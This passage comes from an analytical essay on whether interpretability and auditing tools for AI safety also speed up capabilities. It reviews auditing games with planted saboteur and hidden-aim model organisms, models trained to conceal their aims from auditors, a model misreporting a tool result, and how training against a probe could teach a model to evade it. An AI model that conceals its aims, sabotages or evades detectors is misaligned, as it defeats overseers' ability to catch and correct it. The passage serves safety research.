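The automated agent clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted the sabotage in the other two, but the agent left this evidence out when it combined thousands of results into an overall report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The harmless models were also unusually erratic, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than they would have been among Anthropic's released models. Better methods of summarising transcripts would have helped, but a feature dictionary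 would not have fixed the omission from the report.

Transcripts can also be enough to compare two models, a task for which Anthropic has used dictionaries. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on pairs of replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model listed the differences within each pair and summarised those that recurred. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read the replies, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's text.

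The two methods were about equally accurate at predicting differences in new replies, but the language model's descriptions were usually easier to use. For example, when one version of Gemini used more tables, the language model's description mentioned tables, while the other method's output listed more vertical bars and hyphens. Both methods use only the replies, so this result isn't evidence against Anthropic's practice of comparing features inside saved versions of its own models.

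The same experiments included a case that neither method could solve. The researchers compared Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption almost never showed in the replies, so both methods revealed only that the altered model wrote shorter and worse answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption.

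### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these audits except the Gemini comparison concern flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so white-box tools may do better on planted behaviours than on those that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may also be easier for black-box tools to find. User sampling exposed the model that favours Anthropic's staff because, when the model wrote the user's message, it often claimed to be from Anthropic, as users in its training conversations had. A model that developed a bias naturally might not reveal it this way.

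*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours nobody had planted. An automated pipeline looked for surprising replies in ordinary transcripts and edited the prompts to see what made the behaviour more or less common. In one case, Gemma made a coding mistake because a function's parameters had misleading names. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

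None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript, although the researchers had chosen them for having helped in earlier auditing games. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but the transcript normally showed these already, and the output almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour.

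Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and the study did not test whether auditors could find hidden aims. Anyone who can run the model can also check an edit directly. Auditors more often use these tools to find out what a model believed, for instance whether it knew that it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such findings often imply a causal claim. Learning that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if it would not have bypassed the restriction without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

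Success in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that a tool will help with natural behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* also reports that results on planted behaviours can vary a lot with the training method, and AuditBench found the same across its four groups of models. One planted aim could be found only with a natural language autoencoder, but the critics can't assume that real audits will need one too. Defenders of low spillover have no better grounds for assuming that text completion will work on a model that never trained on documents about itself.

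### Control of the chat format

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling are black-box methods, but an ordinary customer may be unable to use them because a chat service puts its own markers around each message and starts the model's reply itself. Text completion requires removing those markers, user sampling requires ending the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn, and prefilling requires writing part of the model's turn. Developers can do all of this with their own models, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model. Outside auditors of a closed model need the developer to allow it.

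The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 30.9% of the time with Petri's transcripts. The benchmark didn't test a helper that wrote 100 ordinary chat prompts at a time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement to 58.0% came from changing the format rather than asking more varied questions. If most of it came from the questions, outsiders could get similar results with the access they already have. Either way, letting an auditor control the format reveals much less about a model than sharing its weights, and it requires no interpretability tool.

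### Models that conceal more

Better concealment could make black-box audits less useful. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a black-box auditor found planted biases more often in models that talked about them more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. The results on the open copy of Anthropic's model agree with this. After more thorough training against confession, user sampling stopped working, but the related dictionary feature still became active.

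Even then, auditors may not be able to rely on white-box tools. *How to train your model organism* found a similar pattern when its auditor had such tools, and in AuditBench the tools' average benefit disappeared on models with the harsher training. The improved honesty steering is an exception because it worked on document-trained models with either kind of training against confession, but nobody has reported this success on the conversation-trained models.

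These models also learned only to avoid admitting their behaviour in words. None was trained to make its activations look benign. The experiments so far include no model that recognises an audit and behaves well throughout, so they can't show whether a dictionary, a verbaliser or a simple probe would find such a model's aim.

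## What the same tools have contributed to building models

Developers have used the auditors' tools to repair training data, choose examples and calculate rewards. This work came after 2022, when Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that insights from transparency research had not yet helped anyone improve a model. Most of the measured gains are modest, and they come from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence is weaker for the bigger claims that interpretability will change how developers train or design models.

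### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example from Anthropic, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

Anthropic's staff read an early natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. Even before the word "vodka", one description mentioned broken English, probably translated from Russian. When the staff replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" alone couldn't explain the switch to Russian.

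The same pattern appeared in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language, such as Korean or Arabic, long before the model wrote any of it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool wasn't just naming languages at random.

The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language, so the staff thought somebody might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the replies as they were. A model trained on such pairs would learn to reply in a foreign language to English prompts with faint foreign traces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data of this kind.

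The language investigation is the clearest documented case of one tool serving both safety and product quality in a single audit. Anthropic's staff also used the tool to look for the model's unspoken suspicions of being tested, and to find out why it had misreported a tool's result. Anthropic published the language investigation in its alignment assessment, directly after the one on misreported results. But a reply in the wrong language is a fault that customers would complain about, not a deception, and a developer with no interest in safety would want to fix it.

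The tool was useful here, as it is to auditors, because nobody has to know in advance what to look for. A probe trained to detect lies would probably have found nothing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is difficult to imagine what question they could have investigated with a more specific tool to learn the same thing.

The value of the discovery is harder to judge, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how many faulty examples there were or whether removing them stopped the switching. Anyone could see the fault by reading the replies, and a simple language-identification program could have found the mismatched pairs once someone thought to look for them. The tool may therefore have saved a lot of time on a problem that Anthropic would have solved eventually.

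Anthropic also found faulty training tasks by monitoring dictionary features. Separately, its staff used natural language autoencoders to study "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 calculated that an answer was 24 but kept writing a wrong answer such as 48. They had suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers. Faults like these waste compute or teach a model bad habits, so fixing them should make it more capable, but Anthropic has not published a measured improvement from fixing any of them.

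Goodfire is trying to turn this kind of fault-finding into a general method. Its publication list, *Research*, includes 2026 work on using probes to trace undesirable behaviour to post-training data, and on revealing what a model will learn from a dataset before training. The list also includes studies of evaluation awareness.

### Choosing what to train on

Developers fine-tune language models on large collections of example conversations, many of which teach much the same thing. A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts each example covers, so a developer can keep a smaller and more varied set. Yang, Nie and colleagues proposed this method at Meta in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). They report that it produced more capable models than other selection methods did, and that the models took less compute to train.

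A more detailed test came from researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*. They selected 50,000 conversations from Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,000. First they used the model Qwen3-8B to turn each conversation into a single vector, and they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on these vectors. A program then built up the selection one conversation at a time, looking for those that would add most to its score. Slightly simplified, the score is

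score = Σ (total activation of concept f in the selection)^γ, with 0 < γ < 1

where the sum runs over all concepts f. Because γ is less than 1, covering a new concept is worth more than covering a familiar one again. If γ were ½, for example, raising a concept's total from 0 to 1 would add 1 to the score, but raising it from 100 to 101 would add only about 0.05. A separate model's quality ratings give better conversations more weight, and quotas stop the program from choosing too many short ones.

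The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on the resulting data and compared it with the full collection, a random selection and MIG, an earlier method in which a language model tags every conversation by subject. The overall score gives equal weight to six objective benchmarks, on subjects such as maths and coding, and three subjective ones.

| Training data | Overall, 1.7B | Overall, 4B | Overall, 8B | Objective, 1.7B | Objective, 4B | Objective, 8B |
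|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 939,000 | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 | 63.02 | 77.97 | 80.03 |
| Random 50,000 | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 | 61.52 | 76.35 | 75.75 |
| MIG 50,000 | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 | 61.97 | 76.64 | 81.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder 50,000 | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 | 63.19 | 77.35 | 80.26 |

Models trained on the selected conversations scored higher overall than those trained on the full collection at every size, but almost all of the advantage came from the subjective benchmarks. On the objective ones, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.62 points to a gain of 0.23. A developer who trained on 5% of the data would therefore get a model that did about as well on maths and coding.

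A random selection of the same size saves just as much training, so the autoencoder's contribution is only the extra points, between 2.6 and 4.3 overall. The largest of these gains may partly reflect an unusually poor run on randomly selected data, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after that training, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.7. Against MIG, the gain was at most one point in these runs and between 0.6 and 1.6 points when the researchers repeated the training three times.

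The autoencoder's clearer advantage was speed. The whole selection took 7 hours and 22 minutes on one GPU, compared with 36 hours and 34 minutes for MIG, where tagging takes up most of the time. Training the autoencoder and applying it to the conversations took about five minutes. When Cui and colleagues also left out the quality ratings, the selection took about 3 hours and 20 minutes and nearly matched MIG's score on the largest model.

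Unlike an auditor's dictionary, this autoencoder learns from one vector per conversation instead of one per token, and nobody has to label its features. A developer could build one in minutes from published descriptions of the method, without help from an audit.

Other researchers use features in a way that is closer to auditing. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) find features that are often active when a model does a particular task. They intervene on these features to identify the ones that affect the result, then fine-tune the model on the examples that activate those most. On maths problems with Gemma 2 2B, this beat training on the full dataset by 17.4% while using half the data. That is a large gain, but for one small model on one kind of task. Part of it could also come from dropping poor examples, which other selection methods do too. However, Shi and colleagues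 report that their method outperformed established ones based on quality and diversity, which is better evidence that the features helped.

Features can also help to organise reinforcement learning. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM Post-training Data Engineering with Model Internals from Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to vary the problems in each batch, put easier problems first and filter out bad ones. These changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's average accuracy by 3% over GRPO, the standard algorithm, and the model reached a target accuracy in 20% fewer steps. The autoencoder worked across model families, so a team might be able to reuse one that someone else trained.

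A developer could save more by not starting an unhelpful training run. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) proposes a score based on sparse autoencoder features to forecast how post-training on one subject will affect a model's performance on others.

The biggest claimed speed-up was tested mostly on images. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) select a new subset of the training data for each pass. They start with examples that have common features and gradually add examples with rare ones, while a penalty limits how often the same examples are reused. Training was more than twice as fast as training on all the data, and accuracy was at least as high. But four of the five benchmarks were image-classification tasks, and the fifth used RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text rather than generating it. The result is therefore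 little evidence of how much the method would speed up chatbot training.

Some researchers now release dictionaries with developers in mind. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is an open collection of sparse autoencoders for many of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its full title calls the features "development tools", and it presents them as useful for building models as well as interpreting them. An auditor could use the same files to look for deception. This supports the critics' view that the tools serve both purposes, although the release doesn't show how much developers gain from them.

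All of these language-model results come from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They don't show that the methods would save much in pretraining, which usually takes far more data, or that they would improve on the selection methods that leading companies use but don't publish.

### Probes as a source of rewards

In reinforcement learning, every attempt needs a score. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but checking the facts in a long answer usually takes a person or a strong model with web search. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study published in February, replaced most of this checking with probes on the model's activations.

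They worked with Gemma 3 12B and a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in the model's answers and looked them up. Prasad's team then trained one probe to find such claims and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model has to decide whether to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem, and the reward is

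reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original model reads the text and judges its legibility and relevance. Without these terms, the model being trained might learn to write unreadable text that happens to score well with the probe.

The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any corrections. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 came from the claims the model fixed. The system also generated 32 versions of each retraction or correction and used the probes to choose among them.

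When the researchers let the original Gemma, before this training, respond to the same alarms and inserted its responses into the answer, false claims fell by about 31%. So roughly half of the headline reduction didn't depend on using the probes as rewards.

The researchers generated 256 possible responses to each false claim and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The responses chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about its errors that its ratings didn't reflect.

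Prasad's team spent about $3,818 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. This is the best evidence that reading a model's internals can make an otherwise very expensive kind of training affordable.

Whether the training made the model more capable depends on what counts as capability. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the trained and original models, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, no better than chance. But the trained model's answers had fewer factual errors, which makes them more useful, and customers would pay for that.

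The system caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those, or about a third of the total. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, so its mistakes could have affected both, though the researchers checked many of the grades by hand.

Despite the paper's title, this method uses probes much like those that detect lies, not a dictionary of features. Auditors can therefore use a technique that is valuable in training without relying on the more general tools. The strongest evidence that interpretability tools are useful to developers is for probes, which depend least on shared infrastructure.

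### Training against the detector

The usual objection to this kind of training is that it teaches a model to evade the detector. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe on its activations signals deception. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving people, or by representing its deception in a way that the probe doesn't recognise. The second outcome would be worse than not training at all, because the developer would lose the detector and think the problem had gone away.

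Goodfire's main reply is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations unless its text changes too. Prasad and colleagues also found that the probes chose equally good responses when run on the trained model's activations, so training had apparently not made the probes less reliable. They conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier in this case than evading the probe, but concede that more training could reverse this.

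The frozen copy prevents the most direct way to cheat, but a model could still learn to write false statements that the copy doesn't recognise as false. This risk is probably smaller for factual errors than for deception, because a model making factual errors has no particular aim to protect. The experiment also covers only one 12-billion-parameter model and 360 training steps. It suggests that training on probes can work for hallucinations, but much more evidence would be needed before anyone trained against a detector that auditors rely on to catch a scheming model.

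### Intentional design

Goodfire has much larger ambitions for interpretability in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a programme for controlling what a model learns from each example. In its main illustration, a model trains on text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. The developer wants only the resulting improvement in maths, but the model also learns to talk like a pirate.

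A sparse autoencoder can help to separate the two. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the activations to fit the example better. For each feature i, Goodfire calculates

effect on feature i = average over tokens of a(i) × (d(i) · g)

where a(i) is the feature's strength, d(i) is its direction and g is the gradient. The result is a list of labelled features that the example would affect. On the pirate text, the list includes features for pirate speech but also some for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So".

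According to the essay, removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the text still rewards talking like a pirate, and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms let a developer choose what a model learns, and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, which calculates the gradients). The essay doesn't describe these algorithms or report results for the pirate example. Goodfire acknowledges that a developer could solve the pirate problem by ordinary means, such as writing maths solutions without the pirate speech.

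The essay predicts that intentional design will let models learn from far fewer examples and from feedback in plain language. It compares this advance to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering. These are still hopes, as the company says its present techniques shape relatively simple behaviours. Its main worked example is the research on hallucinations, which used probes rather than this breakdown of the gradient.

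The programme is still relevant to the dispute because Goodfire argues, much as the critics do, that each improvement in interpretability will lead to better ways of training models. The company presents this as a safety advantage, since a developer could use the same methods to stop a model from learning bad values. It also says that it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence or bring about recursive self-improvement.

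Using the tools in training could also make audits harder. If a developer has used a dictionary to shape a model, a clean result from that dictionary is weaker evidence that the model is honest. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Developers could guide training with tools that need less compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keep slower ones, such as activation oracles, for the final tests. The company calls all such solutions hypothetical and notes that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent things may fail together. If developers adopted this arrangement, auditors would depend more on the slower, compute-intensive general-purpose tools than they do now.

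### Cheaper inference

There is much less evidence that these tools make finished models cheaper to run. The hallucination study offers one small saving. Its probes also worked on the trained model's activations, so a company could use them without keeping a second copy of the model in memory. But the full system costs more to run than the original model because it generates 32 versions of each correction.

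Finding a small circuit for one behaviour could help someone build a specialised model, but it doesn't make a general one smaller. In Arora and colleagues' grammar test, a tiny fraction of the model's neurons accounted for nearly all of its behaviour on the task. A developer can't delete the rest, because the model's other abilities depend on them.

Companies can also use sparse autoencoder features for tasks alongside a model. In October 2025, Goodfire described using probes built on these features to detect personal information in a live system at the Japanese company Rakuten. This is a commercial use of the features, but it does not change the cost of running the language model itself.

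### From induction heads to new architectures

A better architecture could have a far larger effect than any of these methods because everyone who trains a model could adopt it. The best-known candidate is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model design from December 2022.

H3's designers wanted to replace most of the attention in a transformer, the standard architecture. Attention compares every position in a text with the others, so the computation it needs grows with n², where n is the text's length. H3 uses state space models, which carry information forward in a running summary, and its computation grows in proportion to n log n. When a text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the computation for attention rises 100-fold, while n log n rises about 13-fold.

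Earlier state space models were poor at recalling a particular token from earlier in a text. To address this, the H3 team drew on interpretability research from Anthropic, which had found parts of transformers called induction heads. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head makes the model more likely to repeat whatever followed it the first time. The H3 team used small tests of this ability to find what state space models lacked, and designed their new layer to supply it. Hyena, a later design based on H3, also drew on the induction head research.

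Some safety researchers saw H3 as the first real example of interpretability advancing capabilities. Others replied in 2023 that people had credited interpretability with such advances before, and that none of those advances had contributed to the leading models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage as models grow, with a few exceptions such as attention and the skip connections that carry activations past a layer. The second group therefore considered another promising design weak evidence of a problem, but accepted that a design that kept its advantage could have a very large effect.

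That reply is less convincing now. Mamba, an influential state space design from late 2023, simplified the H3 layer and was also tested on an induction task. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both released in 2025, combine Mamba-type layers with attention to handle long texts more efficiently. A line of work that drew on interpretability has therefore reached commercial models, although the companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their architectures.

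It is uncertain how much of this came from interpretability. Mamba's own main changes were to let the running summary depend on the input and to make the calculation run efficiently on GPUs, neither of which required knowing about induction heads. Researchers had also tested neural networks on recall long before Anthropic described these heads, so the H3 team might have found the same weakness without that work. The contribution came from a general study of how transformers learn from context, which used none of the dictionaries or verbalisers that auditors use today.

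## How much of a shared tool's effect to charge to safety auditing

An auditor who uses a dictionary or a verbaliser is no more responsible for everything else the tool does than someone who plugs in a lie detector is for everything else that runs on electricity. What counts is the induced work, the tool building that demand from auditing brings about or brings forward. It gives a formula for an audit programme's effect on capabilities:

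spillover = direct effect + Σ over tools (induced work × capability value of that work)

An audit's direct effect is the change it makes to the model or to the cost of building it. This is close to zero for a lie detector but larger for an audit that finds a faulty training task. Induced work can be counted in hours or months of tool building. Its capability value is what each hour or month is worth to model developers, for example in computing and staff time saved.

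### Average shares and actual consequences

An alternative is to add up everything a tool does for developers and assign auditing a share in proportion to how much it uses the tool. Environmental researchers face the same choice in life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's impact from raw materials to waste. In *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, Ekvall (2020) distinguishes attributional studies, which estimate how much of the world's environmental burden belongs to a product, from consequential studies, which estimate how making and using the product changes that burden. For a factory's electricity, an attributional study multiplies consumption by the grid's average emissions per unit. A consequential study identifies which power stations will produce more because of the factory.

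Consequential accounts can also contain reductions. For a Swedish plant that generates electricity while heating homes, Ekvall subtracts the emissions from the other power stations it displaces. An audit can likewise take engineers and chips away from work on stronger models, and that reduction should count as a negative entry.

*Market information in life cycle assessment* sums up the consequential question about a future action as "What will happen if we do or don't do this?" The attributional question is whom to blame. People use the low-spillover claim to decide whether to fund audits and share the results, so they need an answer to the consequential question. Average shares are easier to calculate than induced work because they require only a log of who used the tool, while induced work requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

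### Three invented audits

All the figures in these examples are invented, and none of the audits has a direct effect on the model.

An auditor trains a linear probe on activations that a company already saves. She spends most of her time writing examples, but she also spends five hours fixing a bug in the shared code that saves the activations. If nobody else would have fixed the bug, and each hour of her work on it saves developers $200, the charge to safety auditing is $1,000. Charging by share of use would instead give $100,000, because the code is worth $1 million a year to developers and auditors account for 10% of its use.

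Another auditor searches transcripts with a published dictionary. She spends 50 hours correcting its labels and publishes the corrections. Other users would have made half of them anyway, so her audit induced 25 hours of work. At $400 an hour, the charge to auditing is $10,000. The dictionary is worth $2 million a year to developers and audits make up 5% of its use, so auditing's average share is again $100,000.

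Suppose an audit programme commissions a new general method for reading activations, which arrives three months earlier than it otherwise would have. If developers gain $1 million a month from the method, the programme is responsible for the full $3 million, including gains to people who do no auditing. If auditors account for 10% of the method's use, an average share of one year's $12 million benefit would be only $1.2 million.

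| Invented audit | Induced work | Value to developers | Charge for induced work | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on existing activations | 5 hours | $200 an hour | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Published dictionary | 25 hours | $400 an hour | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Commissioned method | 3 months | $1 million a month | $3 million | $1.2 million |

Average shares would overcharge the probe audit a hundredfold and undercharge the commissioned method by more than half.

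Deciding which three months to count takes some care. Suppose use of the method grows slowly until a better one replaces it on a fixed date. Starting three months earlier then adds three months when the method is most widely used, so the $1 million has to reflect the method's value at that stage. If the programme also brings the replacement forward, the charge continues.

If the method would never have existed without the programme, its whole contribution to capabilities is charged to the programme. Ekvall describes a similar case in which a decision-maker could shut down a whole production system. Marginal and average figures per unit are then the same, because the whole system depends on the decision.

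### Small accelerations and shared responsibility

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a well-known precedent. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI for safety reasons, and it later became important to commercial chatbots. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes his defence that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety research generally accounts for a small part of capability progress. Christiano's wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

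Conjecture, an AI safety company, replies that small early steps can have large effects later because progress compounds. Whether this is right depends on how progress grows. If capabilities, measured on some index, double every year, raising the index by 1% today means that it reaches every later level log₂(1.01) years sooner, or about five days. The gain stays at five days even as the gap in index points widens.

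Early steps matter more if AI speeds up its own development so much that the growth rate rises in proportion to the index. The index then grows without limit as a definite date approaches, and raising the index by 1% brings that date forward by about 1% of the time remaining. That would be about five weeks if ten years remained, but less than four days if one year did.

Conjecture also objects that these accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano does. If two audit programmes would each have commissioned the invented method, cancelling one alone changes nothing, so each has a charge of zero, even though together they brought the method forward by three months. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would charge each programme $1.5 million, because it averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join.

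That may be a fair way to divide a tool's effect, but basing decisions on shares can lead to bad ones. Carter's *Dilemmas* retells two rescue missions devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the first, four people can save a hundred miners by standing on a platform. One of them could instead save ten other people by herself, and a fifth person would take her place. Her share of the hundred is larger than ten, but she should leave, because the others will save the miners anyway. In the second, nobody can replace her, and she could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred is only 25, but she should stay, because all the miners would die if she left.

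An auditor who uses a published dictionary is like the replaceable rescuer, while a programme that alone can get a method built is like the irreplaceable one. Cases where either of two programmes could get the method built are harder to judge. Parfit once thought that people must also consider the effects of what they do together, but he withdrew this view in *What We Together Do* (1988). *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) examines the cases behind the earlier view, in which several acts are together more than enough to cause a harm.

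For audits, the question is much easier to answer once it is clear who is deciding. A team that knows a rival will commission the method anyway can attribute none of the effect to its own audit, but a funder deciding whether the whole field should demand such methods has to count all three months.

Natural language autoencoders may be a real example. Slava Chalnev developed a very similar method independently of Anthropic, so Anthropic's project may have made the method available only slightly earlier. But if both projects were responding to demand from auditing, that demand could still have made it available much earlier.

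### Whether interpretability favours the defender

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that interpretability helps alignment much more than capabilities. He borrows the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity, where better ventilation and vaccines against whole families of viruses protect people without helping an attacker much. In contrast, making a virus more dangerous in order to study it is certain to create a threat but may not lead to a vaccine.

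Hobbhahn gives six reasons to think interpretability is more like the vaccines. People can act at once if a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, whereas a developer who learns something from the tool still has to turn it into an improvement. Developers can also improve models by trial and error, but he doesn't see how alignment can succeed in the long run without detailed understanding. Interpretability doesn't require building a more capable model or deploying one, and its methods carry over between kinds of network. He also thinks, though he is unsure, that automated tools might one day monitor training quickly enough to catch dangerous developments.

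Several of these reasons now look weaker. Developers have done some of the extra work, using features to choose training data and probes to calculate rewards. Results from auditing games also suggest that interpretability is often unnecessary for finding planted behaviours. And a tool that can describe any activation is as useful for finding coding errors as for finding lies.

Hobbhahn accepts that some research has little or no defender's advantage. His example is Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training data. Hobbhahn thought understanding this might eventually help developers train models faster, though he still favoured publication. Nanda replied that any such effect would be indirect and very hard to predict. Another commenter doubted that most of the six reasons would hold for the tools available when artificial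 general intelligence arrives. The commenter warned that a model trained on the whole internet would know how published tools work and how to manipulate them.

Even if Hobbhahn is right about a defender's advantage, spillover can be large. A tool that helps safety ten times as much as it helps capabilities can still advance capabilities a lot if enough developers use it.

### What to publish

Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan later argued that the decision to publish a piece of work should depend mainly on how much it helps alignment relative to how much it could help capabilities. Under their proposal, researchers would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish low-risk work widely.

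Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it likely that interpretability's benefits for safety and capabilities rise together, which makes the rule harder to apply. A tool worth 10 units to safety and 2 to capabilities has the same ratio as one worth 100 and 20, but publishing the second gives developers ten times as much capabilities benefit. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so a run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next important one will be harmless.

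Measuring the effect of publishing a tool also requires a separate estimate of what would happen without publication. If a company builds a general tool for its audits, its own developers can use it whether or not the company publishes it. Publishing adds the value rivals get from the tool until they would have built something similar. Secrecy therefore limits the spillover to rivals but not to the company's own developers.

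Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should remain open. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes his argument that if the field succeeds enough to matter strategically, it will come across serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He would like researchers to share results freely within a network whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities. At the time, he guessed that the field was not close to finding such improvements, and he thought keeping direct capability research private was much more important.

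His prediction is plausible, and the gains developers have since made could be an early sign of it. But his network would be difficult to run, because most white-box audits of leading models happen inside the companies that build them. A strict promise could stop a company from fixing a faulty training task that its own audit had found. It would be easier to restrict only insights with an unusually large potential effect, such as a better architecture, provided researchers recognised them in time.

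The main reply to such caution was that transparency research had brought almost no capability gains, and that researchers could measure safety and capabilities separately. In comments on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, one participant still knew of no major capabilities advance that depended on interpretability, and warned against treating a paper that introduces a technique as proof that the technique works well. Another argued that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had shaped many people's thinking about neural networks, and compared his influence to that of a good linear algebra textbook, which may help many researchers without leading to any identifiable result.

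The claim about the track record needs updating, though the measured gains remain modest. Separate measurement misses the time a shared tool saves other teams, and diffuse influence like Olah's, though probably real, is even harder to measure. Auditing is responsible only for the part of that influence that resulted from demand from audits, which is likely much smaller than the whole.

### Ways to loosen the tie

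The simplest way to reduce spillover is to use probes and black-box tests where they suffice. This often reduces accuracy only slightly. According to *The Story So Far* (2026), dictionary-type tools have generally failed to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection. The loss is greater when the model has an aim that nobody has thought to list. An auditor could start with the simpler methods and turn to general tools only if some behaviour remained unexplained, but if the model's aim were well hidden, she might never see any such behaviour.

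Reusing open dictionaries also avoids most induced work. But an auditor then has to accept the publisher's choice of model, layer and training text, and a published dictionary is little help with a closed model. The charge may still not be exactly zero, because a publisher might cite auditors' use of one dictionary when seeking funding for the next.

Developers could also release a detector without the method for training it. This would achieve almost nothing for linear probes, because the method is textbook statistics. Withholding the method makes more sense when it is new and general, but outsiders could then run the detector without being able to rebuild it or find out why it fails.

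Releasing a tool but withholding its training method could prevent some of the most useful scrutiny. The UK's AI Security Institute found the threshold discrepancy in the 2025 deception probe's released code, and the team that trained a natural language autoencoder on deliberately false summaries used Anthropic's training code. Neither could have done this with only the finished tool. People can also practise evading a released detector, so withholding only its training method might reduce scrutiny without protecting the detector.

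Sharing the full method with selected outside evaluators would preserve some scrutiny, because they could retrain the detector and look for mistakes. But the public would have to trust both the evaluators' judgement and the developer's choice of evaluators. The arrangement would also exclude independent researchers, who are often the most willing to test a favourable result.

McKernon and Shovelain suggest choosing safer topics within interpretability. They consider it safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because insight into its plans could help improve its planning. This favours hidden-objective audits, but a verbaliser that can describe a model's aims can also describe its plans. They also consider interpretability for people safer than interpretability for AI, because the latter could help a model improve itself. That distinction has become hard to maintain now that language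 models label features, describe activations and conduct audits.

They acknowledge that if cautious researchers leave the field, commercial teams may do the same work less carefully. They suspect this effect is small because commercial researchers greatly outnumber those focused on safety. But if commercial teams would build the tools anyway, an auditor who refuses to help prevents little capability progress and may miss something dangerous.

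### How to measure induced work

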